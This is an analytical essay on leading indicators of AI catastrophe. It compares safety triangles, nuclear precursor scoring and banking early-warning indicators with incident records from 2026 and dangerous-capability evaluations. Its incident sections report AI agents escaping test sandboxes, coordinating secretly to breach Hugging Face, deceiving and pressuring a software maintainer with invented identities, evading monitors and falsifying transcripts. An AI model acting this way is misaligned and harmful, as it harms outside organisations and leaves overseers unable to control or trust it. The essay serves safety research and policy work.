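
### Heinrich's triangle

Managers had an old reason to think that injury rates indicate the risk of disaster. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird, another insurance researcher, drew a similar triangle with different numbers, based on about 1.75 million accident reports.

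Minor injuries can far outnumber deaths without the ratio between them being fixed. A company therefore can't assume that preventing minor injuries will prevent deaths, although the triangle is often read that way. Suppose that in an industry, falls cause 1,000 minor injuries and one death a year, while explosions cause 10 minor injuries and four deaths. Averaged over both kinds of accident, the industry has about 200 minor injuries per death. If managers halve the number of falls, minor injuries drop by about half, but deaths drop only from 5 to 4.5, because explosions cause most of the deaths.

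Hopkins cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who argues that many commentators have misread the triangle in this way and that minor accidents are not generally precursors of major ones. The original numbers are also in doubt. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who reviewed Heinrich's work in 2011, could not find the data behind them.

Later studies have tested the idea directly, with mixed results. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) compared large US airlines in the 1990s and found that passengers on airlines with fewer non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly higher risk of death, although fatal crashes are so rare that this could easily be chance. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018), by contrast, studied records from more than 25,000 US mining sites and found that less severe injuries helped to predict later deaths at the same site.

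The two results are compatible if minor and fatal accidents share more causes in mining than in flying. A moving vehicle or falling rock can bruise or kill a miner, depending on luck, whereas turbulence that injures a passenger has little to do with most fatal crashes. Small events are therefore useful as warnings when the same mechanism could have produced a large one.

The same test can help select AI incidents. An agent that gets around a permission check to finish a coding task may do so for the same reason that a more capable agent would later evade its operators. A chatbot that insults a customer probably has a different problem. Yorio and Moore could check the link against deaths at thousands of sites, but for AI, the claim that small and large events share a cause has to rest on an understanding of how models work, which is still limited.

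### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses how close each event came to a meltdown, rather than assuming a fixed ratio between small events and large ones. It set up its accident sequence precursor programme in 1979, shortly after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. An independent review had recommended such a programme the year before, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

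The programme starts with the reports that plant operators must file when something goes wrong. NRC staff discard reports of events that had little effect on safety, such as the failure of a component whose backups all remained available. In 2024 they discarded 141 of 165 reports and analysed 24 events (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

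For each remaining event, the analysts use a risk model of the plant, which sets out the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core. They match the failures that occurred to those sequences (NRC, 1999), then calculate the chance that everything else that could have prevented core damage would also have failed.

Here is a simplified, invented example. A plant loses its outside power supply while one of its two emergency generators is already broken. To damage the core, the other generator would also have to fail (a chance of 0.02), then a backup cooling pump (0.05), and then the operators' attempt to restore power in time (0.1). If those failures are independent,

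$$P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{event}) = 0.02 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

or one in 10,000. Had both generators been in working order, the chance would have been only one in 500,000. The broken generator made the same power cut 50 times as dangerous, even though in both cases the plant would most likely have come through without damage.

Sometimes inspectors find that a safety system has been defective for months, even though nothing dramatic has happened. The analysts then calculate how much the defect increased the chance of core damage while it lasted. If the defect raised the annual chance from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 for half a year, the increase is about one in 2,000. By either measure, the NRC calls an event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

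The best-known significant precursor is a defect at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. After the plant shut down to refuel in February 2002, workers found that several nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel were leaking through cracks. Around one nozzle, corrosion had eaten through steel that was normally 165 millimetres thick, leaving only a thin layer of stainless steel to hold in the reactor's cooling water, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

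If that layer had burst, the plant would have needed pumps to force water into the reactor and a drain, called the emergency sump, to collect the escaped water so it could be pumped back in. But the high-pressure pumps had design problems, and debris could have clogged the sump. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) concluded that all these defects together had raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000, which was six times the threshold for a significant precursor. When the NRC (2004) released a preliminary version, it explained that the figure applied to the year before the discovery.

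The analysis came almost three years after the discovery, too late to serve as a warning at Davis-Besse. The programme's main purpose has been to measure the combined risk from all US plants. The quality of its analysis also depends on the underlying risk model, and the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* records that the agency had not foreseen this type of damage. But once inspectors had found the damage, analysts could fit it into the model because engineers had long studied what happens when a reactor loses its cooling water.

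The number of actual accidents provides a rough check on the programme's estimates. From 1969 to 2005 its analysts reviewed 63,005 events and conditions, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. They put the probability of core damage above one in a million for 262 of them, above one in 1,000 for 26 and above one in 10 for three. The sum of the precursors' probabilities is the average number of core-damage accidents to expect. The published counts are in broad bands, so this sum could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.6. US commercial plants had one such accident in those years, at Three Mile Island. That is consistent with the estimates, but a single accident would also be compatible with any true average from about 0.03 to 5.6. The check is weaker still if the sum already includes Three Mile Island.

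People who investigate AI incidents can ask, as the NRC does, what else would have had to go wrong to cause a catastrophe. The answer distinguishes an escape that three further safeguards would have stopped from one that ended only because the model stopped trying. Estimating the probability of those further failures is much harder. Nuclear engineers have test records for pumps and generators, and fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, doubt that fault trees would be enough by themselves for catastrophic AI risks, which also involve economic and political factors and the interactions among them. An attacker or a capable model might also look for a way around the next safeguard, which a pump does not do. If each analysis took three years, developers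 would have replaced the model several times before the analysts finished.

### An indicator tested against real crises

Banking crises are common enough for economists to score an indicator by its hits and false alarms. Many crises follow years of unusually fast borrowing. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that serves the world's central banks, therefore compare the amount that a country's households and companies owe with the size of its economy. The credit-to-GDP gap is the difference between this ratio and its long-run trend:

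$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{\text{credit}}{\text{GDP}} - \text{trend}$$

If private debt is 150% of GDP and the trend is 138%, the gap is 12 percentage points. The economists calculate each year's trend only from data up to that year, which is all a forecaster would have had at the time.

Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe tested the gap in *Asset Prices, Financial and Monetary Stability* (2002), using data from 34 countries between 1960 and 1999. An alarm set at 4 percentage points would have caught nearly 80% of the crises a year ahead and gone off falsely in about 18% of the other years. That is a good result for a single indicator, but crises began in only about 3% of the years in these countries. In 1,000 such years, the alarm would catch about 24 of roughly 30 crises and go off falsely about 175 times, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

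Even so, regulators adopted the indicator, because responding to a false alarm does fairly little harm. It makes lending somewhat more expensive for a while, but banks stay open. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, advised regulators to use the gap as a starting point for deciding how much extra capital banks should hold against losses. Under its formula, the extra requirement starts when the gap reaches 2 percentage points and rises to a maximum of 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. National authorities may depart from the formula when other evidence contradicts it.

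An alarm also has to come early enough for banks to raise the capital. In *Evaluating Early Warning Indicators of Banking Crises*, Mathias Drehmann and Mikael Juselius (2014) looked for indicators that give warning at least a year and a half before a crisis, but no more than five years, since regulators who act too early may lose support before the crisis comes. They found that the gap performed best at the longer end of that range. The share of income that borrowers spend on repaying debt was a better indicator in the last two years before a crisis, so the best indicator depends on how much time the response needs.

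Borio and Lowe picked the 4-point threshold after seeing which crises it would have caught, which makes their original result look better than it should. The financial crisis of 2007–08 was a fairer test. Borio and Drehmann found in 2009 that a version of the indicator that included property prices would have warned of trouble in several countries, including the United States. A country's own credit gap is less useful when its banks lose money abroad, as German and Swiss banks did on American mortgages. AI indicators could similarly miss risks from abroad if a government measures only the models that its own companies develop.

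Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl (2011) compared real-time estimates of the US gap with estimates for the same dates that used later data. They found that the revisions were often as large as the gap itself, mainly because new data changed the trend. Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the BIS replied in 2014 that regulators have only the real-time gap, and that this version has the record of predicting crises. Their reply is convincing about forecasting, since an indicator can be useful even if it estimates the true excess of debt poorly, but it also means that the case for the gap depends almost entirely on its record.

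Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina (2011) objected that the gap often stays high after a boom has ended, because debt falls more slowly than the economy. A regulator who followed it mechanically could make banks hold more capital in the middle of a recession. Defenders of the gap accept that it is a poor guide to when banks should be allowed to use up the extra capital, and recommend other measures for that decision. An AI indicator that works well for deciding when to tighten safeguards could likewise be a bad guide to when it is safe to relax them.

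AI researchers can copy most of this procedure. They can fix a threshold in advance, use only data that were available at the time, publish the false alarms alongside the hits, and test the indicator on events that weren't used to design it. But they don't have a list of crises like the 38 that Borio and Lowe had. The AI events frequent enough to provide such a list, such as security breaches and escapes from test environments, are much less severe than a catastrophe.

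## Incident counts, harm tallies and near misses

There is no list of past AI catastrophes, but two public databases collect smaller harms that reached the news. In 2026 several AI companies and a government laboratory also disclosed that, during tests, AI agents had attacked real computer systems or tried to deceive real people. Whether these records give any warning of a catastrophe depends on how people find the events, who has to report them, and what stopped each event from going further.

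### How the public databases count

The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI set up, relies on the public to submit news stories about events in which an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Editors decide whether each story describes a new incident or belongs with one already filed. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead uses software to scan large numbers of news articles, pick out those about harm from AI and group the ones that cover the same event. The OECD counts an event as an incident if harm occurred and as a hazard if harm could plausibly have followed.

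The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor use different methods and give very different totals. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor has recently added several hundred events in a typical month.

Both databases depend on journalists. If the number of AI harms had stayed level while the share that journalists wrote about grew from 2% to 3%, the recorded total would have risen by 50%, nearly as much as the AI Incident Database's total did in 2025.

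Totals also change after the year ends. The AI Index's 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023, but figures in the next edition imply about 149, presumably because editors had kept adding older cases. Incidents then grew by a factor of 2.4 in two years, from 149 to 362, while the share of firms using AI in OECD countries grew by a factor of 2.3, so the number of incidents per firm using AI barely changed. The comparison is crude, because many incidents involve private users and firms may use AI more heavily than they did, but wider use alone could account for most of the increase.

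Incident counts also depend on how incidents are defined. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed that the AI Incident Database add one category for risks that had not yet caused harm and another for repeats of a known failure by the same system. If a chatbot gives 5,000 patients the same dangerous advice, the total can rise by one or by 5,000, depending on how editors treat repeats. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI incident is and adopted a working definition that includes near misses.

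The public databases are weakest on near misses. Journalists seldom hear about an agent that escaped a company's test environment and did no damage, so the events most like the early steps of a loss of control are among the least likely to appear in the databases.

### What a denominator would change

Dividing an incident count by the amount of use gives a rate. For agents, a natural unit of use is the agent-hour, meaning one agent working for one hour. Suppose agents cause 10 security incidents in a million agent-hours one year and 40 in 10 million the next. The total has quadrupled, but the rate has fallen from 10 per million agent-hours to 4. The rate shows whether the agents are getting safer, while the total shows how much harm to prepare for.

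Developers know how much their agents run but rarely publish the figure. When outside investigators examined more than a thousand very long agent transcripts at OpenAI in August 2026, the company redacted some of the quantitative detail as intellectual property. Nobody knows how much agents run on models that anyone can download.

Anthropic came unusually close to publishing a denominator for its incident count. It had found four incidents during cybersecurity tests in which its model Claude was on the open internet, although the testers had told it that it was in a simulation. The company then searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

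Four incidents in 9.2 million is about one in 2.3 million, but that is probably the wrong rate to use. All four happened in tests that a single outside partner had built and misconfigured. A more useful rate would divide them by the number of runs in which Claude had an open connection and a reason to attack something, and there may have been few of those. The reviewer was also Claude, which might overlook behavior it tends to excuse.

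### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure their full skill. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, only a server for fetching software packages. Some had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and looked for ways to cheat.

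OpenAI's technical report shows that trouble with the package server began two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another notes on the package server, and by 26 May used a flaw in it to reach the internet | A team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took administrator control of the server and eventually crashed it | Investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue |
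| 5 to 7 July | | Took the server offline, closed the known gaps, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 to 10 July | Found another flaw in the package service, reached the internet and collected exposed Hugging Face passwords and keys | |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Detected suspicious activity only on 19 July |

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run entirely by AI agents, but the company did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and went public the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its full account on 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in.

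On the same day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research released *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a secret message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. A database editor would probably record all of this as one incident.

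The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Under the agreed terms, they did not examine the events of May, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Still, the best public account of the breach does not address why people who saw the signs did not act on them, which is the question that matters most for early warning.

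Agents reached the internet without permission 46 days before they entered Hugging Face, and OpenAI discovered the takeover of its server six days before the entry. Unlike most near misses, these smaller events led to a larger one by much the same route and were recorded at the time. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. According to its report, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

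As at the Texas City refinery, the warning signs are easier to spot in hindsight, because other agents presumably broke rules that spring without later attacking a company.

### A British test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identified 19 actions by the agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July.

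In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

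AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when it noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within about an hour. According to Callahan, AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. The disclosure was voluntary, because reporting laws for AI are aimed at developers and AISI was testing other organisations' models.

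AISI also published the number of runs for the models involved, which most incident reports lack. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs.

These rates are hard to apply elsewhere. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it had to go beyond the task to succeed, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI declared one security incident, but the same facts could be counted as 10 or 19 incidents.

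AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of the paused tests.

### Tens of thousands of episodes

The incident count seemed to jump sharply on 26 September 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Unnamed sources told her that these included escapes from test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitoring. Some happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The total included both successful and failed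 attempts, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm.

Mills also explained that the number was so large mainly because the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, where the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, 700,000 such runs would produce 10,500 attempts. If a company doubled its testing, its count would double even if its models behaved exactly as before, and if it stopped testing, its count would fall to zero.

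The size of the review is therefore poor evidence that models suddenly became more dangerous in 2026, and better evidence that the public record was incomplete. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that gathers the press reports, describes how OpenAI's agents requested data from a United Nations trade website more than 16,000 times between April and June and got around a filter meant to block them. An independent report made this public in late September. Agents also hijacked a German website in May, and Reuters revealed it months later.

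OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach was the most severe incident the company had seen. If he is right, nearly all of the episodes led to nothing comparable, and a typical one is a weak predictor of a serious breach. An unweighted total counts the takeover of the package server the same as a failed attempt to read a blocked web page, even though the takeover was a much stronger warning.

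Time to detection may be more informative than the total number of incidents. In July OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were on the internet. Parekh notes that when an agent escaped on 20 September, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run.

### What developers had to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Mission Local reports that the office's deputy director for homeland security said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and excludes the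 kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The law also did not cover the German website, or later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta of agents entering other organisations' systems. Reportable incidents go to the state, with no duty to tell the public.

| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some dangerous deception by models outside evaluations | 15 days | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
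| New York, RAISE Act | Incidents involving critical harm | 72 hours | Law takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU, Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days, and 5 for security breaches | OpenAI notified EU authorities |

It is less clear whether EU rules required OpenAI to give that notice, because the model that did most of the hacking was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release.

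The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, has a similar gap. It would require reports of 10 or more deaths, $100 million in damage, a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, and a few other events, but only if they happen outside "structured testing". According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure and cited the breach as a reason for it. The bill was drafted before the attack became public, which may explain why it would not have covered the attack.

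The exemption for tests made sense when a test could affect only the test environment. Developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm regulators and discourage testing. The July tests undermine that reasoning because they reached outsiders who had not agreed to take part. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to cases where a model could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

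An industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has drafted a reporting scheme for its members. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists what they would report, including any case where an AI system enters someone else's system without permission. That definition, like OpenAI's, plainly covers the attack on Hugging Face. The takeover of OpenAI's own package server was the better warning, but it is much less clear that either definition would cover it.

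### How much weight incident data can bear

The best argument for incident data is that the events happened and other people can check them. Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack, and GitHub, which hosted the software project in AISI's case, confirmed that the agent had broken GitHub's rules. Incidents can also show whether test results carry over to the real world. OpenAI (2026) concluded from the breach that hacking abilities seen in evaluations "do apply in real-world settings". And incidents expose dangers that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, so testing each one alone would have missed how hundreds of them divided up the work.

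The incident record depends on what companies choose to disclose, so ranking them by reported incidents would penalise the most open ones. In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean they had none. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards.

The incident record also depends on agents leaving evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. The falsifications were small, but a more capable agent might hide more. The number of known incidents could then fall while the danger rose, which is a worse flaw in an indicator than noise.

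The events of 2026 are also relevant only to loss of control and cyberattacks. They are almost no help in judging whether a novice could make a pathogen with a model's help, and waiting for incidents of that kind would be reckless.

People who agree on the facts of the Hugging Face breach still disagree about what to expect next. Mills reports that some at OpenAI regard it as a one-off caused by an unusual test of an unreleased model, and expect better controls to make later incidents less severe. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. The breach looks like a "deviation" on the scale that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) proposed for loss of control. This is the lowest of three degrees and covers harm that is fairly easy to contain. They warn that calling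 such events "loss of control" could amount to crying wolf.

I think it is hard to argue that these incidents were one-offs. Agents from two companies, in tests run by different organisations, targeted outsiders in the same month, in both cases while trying to complete a difficult task. Minor injuries were a useful warning in mines because of this kind of shared mechanism. Better controls may well make the next incident less severe, but they do not remove the behaviour that strained them.

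### Turning a near miss into a number

The nuclear regulators' method can turn an AI near miss into a leading indicator. One example of a near miss is an agent submitting malicious code to a public software project, as in AISI's test.

Suppose two barriers remain. A human maintainer reviews the code and misses the problem 10% of the time, and an automated scanner misses it 5% of the time. These figures are invented. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that the code gets through is

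$$0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.005$$

or one in 200. But one skill, such as disguising code as a routine repair, might defeat both. The general formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{scanner fails}) \times P(\text{maintainer fails} \mid \text{scanner fails})$$

In the worst case, the maintainer misses everything that the scanner misses, so the second factor is 1 and the chance is 0.05, or one in 20. The chance can't be higher, because the scanner still stops 95% of attempts. The same near miss is therefore up to ten times as serious if the barriers share a weakness.

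OpenAI's barriers shared a weakness. After the takeover in early July, its staff closed the known gaps in the package service but continued to rely on it to separate the agents from the internet. Within days, the agents found another flaw in the same software. An analyst who scored the takeover as if the repaired service were a new, independent barrier would have badly underestimated the danger.

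Adding up the scores measures risk better than counting events does. If a developer records 1,000 minor episodes in one quarter, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, and 10 in the next, each with a one-in-200 chance, the count falls by 99% but the expected number of serious events rises 50-fold, from 0.001 to 0.05. Scoring the tens of thousands of episodes under review this way would probably show that a small fraction of them carried most of the risk.

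The failure rates are hard to estimate. One maintainer's refusal is weak evidence of how often maintainers refuse, and AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Developers could measure some barriers through drills, but would have to repeat the drills as models improved. Even a good estimate would cover only the compromise of the software project, not the further steps to mass harm.

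### What better reporting would have caught

Regulators can only score near misses they know about. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases. In May, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet from a training run, which was both a near miss and an incident during training.

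The reporting deadline would have mattered as much as the definition. OpenAI discovered the server takeover on 5 July. A report due within 15 days could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. A five-day limit would have brought it in by 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face, and a 72-hour limit by 8 July. Under any of these rules, a report on the events of 26 May would have arrived at least a month before the break-in. Whether it would have changed anything depends on whether the regulator had staff who understood it, since OpenAI's own responders looked at the evidence in June and let the test continue.

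Independent investigation would address the other weakness, that a company can decide which questions outsiders may ask. GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, and a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements to protect companies that report early and candidly. Such protection may spare a company that deserved a penalty. But a near-miss system depends on people reporting failures that nobody else would have discovered, so some protection is probably still worthwhile.

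All of these rules start with the developer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argues that this leaves out open models and many agents. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), and New York's also depends on the resources used in training. Yet in June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Once someone runs such a model on their own machine, its developer can't see what it does. Matias and Zhang would base the rules on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, and would collect reports from all the companies that supply or use the agent.

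The disclosed incidents of 2026 came mainly from leading companies' own models, so they do not show how much harm open models are causing. That harm could also be harder to trace. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it could not tell whether the attackers were using a company's model or one they had downloaded. It found out four days later because OpenAI had logs and came forward. If the agents had been running on a downloaded model, there might have been no developer with logs to search, and incident databases would have recorded the attack without a known cause.

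## Tests of dangerous capabilities and trials with people

Incidents become known only after something has gone wrong, so developers and governments look for earlier warning by running dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do tasks that would help someone cause severe harm. Hacking is the best area in which to judge these tests, because real cyberattacks are common enough to compare with the scores. Nobody can make that comparison for biological weapons, so researchers have run trials in which untrained people attempt laboratory work with and without AI.

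### How a capability test works

Evaluators pick out the difficult steps in a pathway and build tasks around them. In a cyberattack on a company, for example, the attacker has to find a way in, steal passwords, move from one computer to the next and take control of the network. The simplest cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a single system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. More complex tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI, a British government body, built a range called The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

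Evaluators then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They give the model hacking tools, adjust its instructions, let it try several times and often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. They also limit how many tokens (fragments of words) it may read and write. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for its easier capture-the-flag challenges, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100 million limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

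Finally, the evaluators compare the results with a threshold set in advance. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. No single test score corresponds exactly to this definition, so deciding whether a model meets it requires judgement. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out the Critical level. Under that standard, the company prepares for the danger unless its tests rule it out.

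### Misleading passes and failures

A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, but also because it ran out of tokens, had poor instructions or got stuck on something irrelevant. It may even recognise the test and deliberately underperform. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the office network that leads to the industrial equipment, so AISI learned little about whether it could attack the equipment itself. A month later, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

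Long tasks add a difficulty of their own. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will finish

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

or 19% of its runs. If its success rate on each step rises to 99%, it will finish 72%. A small improvement in skill can therefore look like a sudden leap, and an evaluator who records only complete attacks will see it late. The average number of steps completed gives earlier notice. Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model in AISI's April results, never finished The Last Ones but completed 16 of its 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

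Evaluators also tend to run few attempts, because each one is expensive. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and at a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success.

Passing a dangerous-capability test does not prove that a model will cause harm, because harm also depends on willingness, access, safeguards and how exposed the victim is. In the test called The Last Ones, no security staff fought back, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

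### AISI's simulated networks in 2026

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much better protected network in every run they completed. The table lists the main results in the order AISI published them.

| Month | Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks | Median cost and time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | |
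| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None | |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429, 42.6 hours |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168, 15.4 hours |

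The May figures come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones is weak evidence that the newer version is better, because two equally able models would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence of progress.

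The December results are much harder to attribute to luck. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

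AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that its results apply to models without their cyber safeguards, not to the public versions. Nobody was monitoring the simulated network, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), they had no passwords but began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold inside.

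Other conditions made the task harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, and the network had no cloud services or real users to exploit. AISI therefore calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC's view is that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But the agency thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections.

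A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, also found a sharp rise, but its hardest tasks were still out of reach. Its FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rates were:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

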